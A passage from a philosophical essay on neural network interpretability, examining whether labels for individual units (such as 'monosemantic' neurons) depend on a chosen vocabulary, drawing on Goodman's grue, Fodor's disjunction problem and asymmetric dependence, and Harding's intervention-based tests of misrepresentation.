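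This supports the view that "monosemantic" has no meaning apart from a vocabulary. Anyone can give a set of inputs one name or divide it among several. An OR in the label doesn't show that a unit represents more than one thing, because which concepts need an OR depends on the language. People who grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which swaps the two colors, would have to mention a time to define "green", so "green" would look like a mixture to them. In the same way, "dog OR cat" looks like two things and "pet" like one because English has the word "pet". Neuroscientists who record from single cells face the same issue, since the variables they test limit what a cell can seem to respond to.

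Goodman (1984) argues that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false, but that the wrong categories make an induction invalid. "Poolhorse" is a poor category in this sense because researchers can't use it to predict anything about pictures from a third collection, whereas they can use "horse" to make a prediction and check it. Researchers can therefore compare vocabularies by how well their words support predictions about new inputs.

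That comparison rules out words like "poolhorse", but it may leave more than one vocabulary. For example, labels from a vocabulary of mammals and from a vocabulary of species could both hold up well on new inputs. The relativist seems to be right, at least on this point. A count of monosemantic units is still informative if researchers say which vocabulary they used and show that its labels hold up on new inputs.

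### Letting the network's use decide

Another view is that the rest of the network determines what a unit represents, and vocabulary limits only what people can say about it. The best argument for this is the pair of units that Guo and colleagues imagined. Both have the same activations and would get the same label from any vocabulary, but only one affects what the network does. If representation is supposed to explain the network's behaviour, what a unit represents must depend partly on that effect.

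In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that the operations using it are sensitive to. For example, a unit's activation might be slightly higher for spaniels than for terriers. If later layers respond only to whether the activation exceeds a threshold, and it does for both breeds, the network doesn't use the difference, and "spaniel" would be the wrong label even if it had the best score.

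Looking at use also helps with what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to an article he published in 1984. Suppose a symbol in the mind means whatever causes it. If both dogs and blows to the head cause the symbol for "dog", it would mean "dog or blow to the head". The symbol could then never be mistaken, because anything that caused it would be part of its meaning.

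Labelling methods face this problem whenever a unit responds to more than one thing. The unit that MILAN described as responding to dog faces is also active on cupcakes. Its activations are consistent with representing both, or with representing dogs and responding to cupcakes by mistake. A formula with OR implies that both causes are part of the meaning, while the single word "dog" implies that the response to cupcakes is an error.

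In 1987, Fodor proposed a solution he called asymmetric dependence. By this account, the unit's response to cupcakes is a mistake if cupcakes activate it only because dogs do, while dogs would activate it even if cupcakes did not. Researchers could try to test this by training the unit to ignore cupcakes and checking whether it still responds to dogs, then doing the reverse. However, the training could also change the unit in other ways.

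Harding's criterion of misrepresentation leads to a more practical test. In her example, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to indicate a noun, and changing nothing else, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Researchers could similarly lower the dog-face unit's activation on pictures of cupcakes. If the network then classifies cupcakes better, the unit's response to them was probably a mistake. If it does worse, the network was probably using the unit for cupcakes too.

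This answer depends on the task, since a response that is a mistake in one task could be useful in another. Harding accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so weaker as explanations. It also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves.

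A more basic objection is that a network's use of a unit may not determine a single content either. A philosopher commenting in the blog discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* argues that causal and functional theories can't produce contents as fine-grained as people usually assume, because whatever relation a mental state has to cows, it also has to undetached parts of cows. For the vertical-rails unit, the alternatives might be "rails" and "evenly spaced vertical edges". If these always occurred together, the network's use of the unit would fit both.

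One could reply that such a difference doesn't matter for explaining the network. If no input or intervention could separate the two contents, the network would behave the same way whichever was correct. This seems a good reply for interpretability research, although accepting it means giving up the idea that every unit has one exact meaning.

Researchers need words to design tests of a unit as well as to describe it. Huang and colleagues could test the neurons for verbs only because they had a task about verbs. Harding's tests require researchers to hold other properties constant, and she acknowledges that they can check only a finite number and that some may be "alien", with no obvious counterpart among existing concepts. An intervention might seem to show that the network uses a unit to represent dogs when it actually uses it to represent a texture that nobody thought to control for. So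 even if the way a network uses a unit determines what the unit represents, researchers who lack the relevant word can still reach the wrong conclusion about it.

### Disagreement between labels

Labels for the same unit often disagree. Two methods can give different labels because one lacks a word, because they used different pictures, or because an explainer model happened to phrase things differently. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that the unit has no determinate content, meaning that no fact settles what it represents.

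The conclusion also assumes that the labels would agree if the unit had a determinate content. Someone could defend this assumption by arguing that content is only the best fit between words and activations, so nothing else could settle what the unit represents when the best fits differ. But on the use view, what later layers do with the unit could settle it, and most labelling methods don't test for that. On the measurement view, the right word may be missing from both lists.

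Suppose two properties go together in the training data, and researchers can't change a network's information about either one without also changing its information about the other. Harding suggests that in some such cases it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent. Failing to separate the properties inside the network would be better evidence of indeterminacy than a comparison of two labels, because it is a much harder test. The conclusion still depends on assuming that the way the network uses its activations determines what they represent, and that a better intervention wouldn't have separated the properties.

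Agreement between labels also doesn't prove that a unit represents something definite, because two sources can make the same mistake, as CLIP-Dissect and human annotators did with the "underwater" unit.
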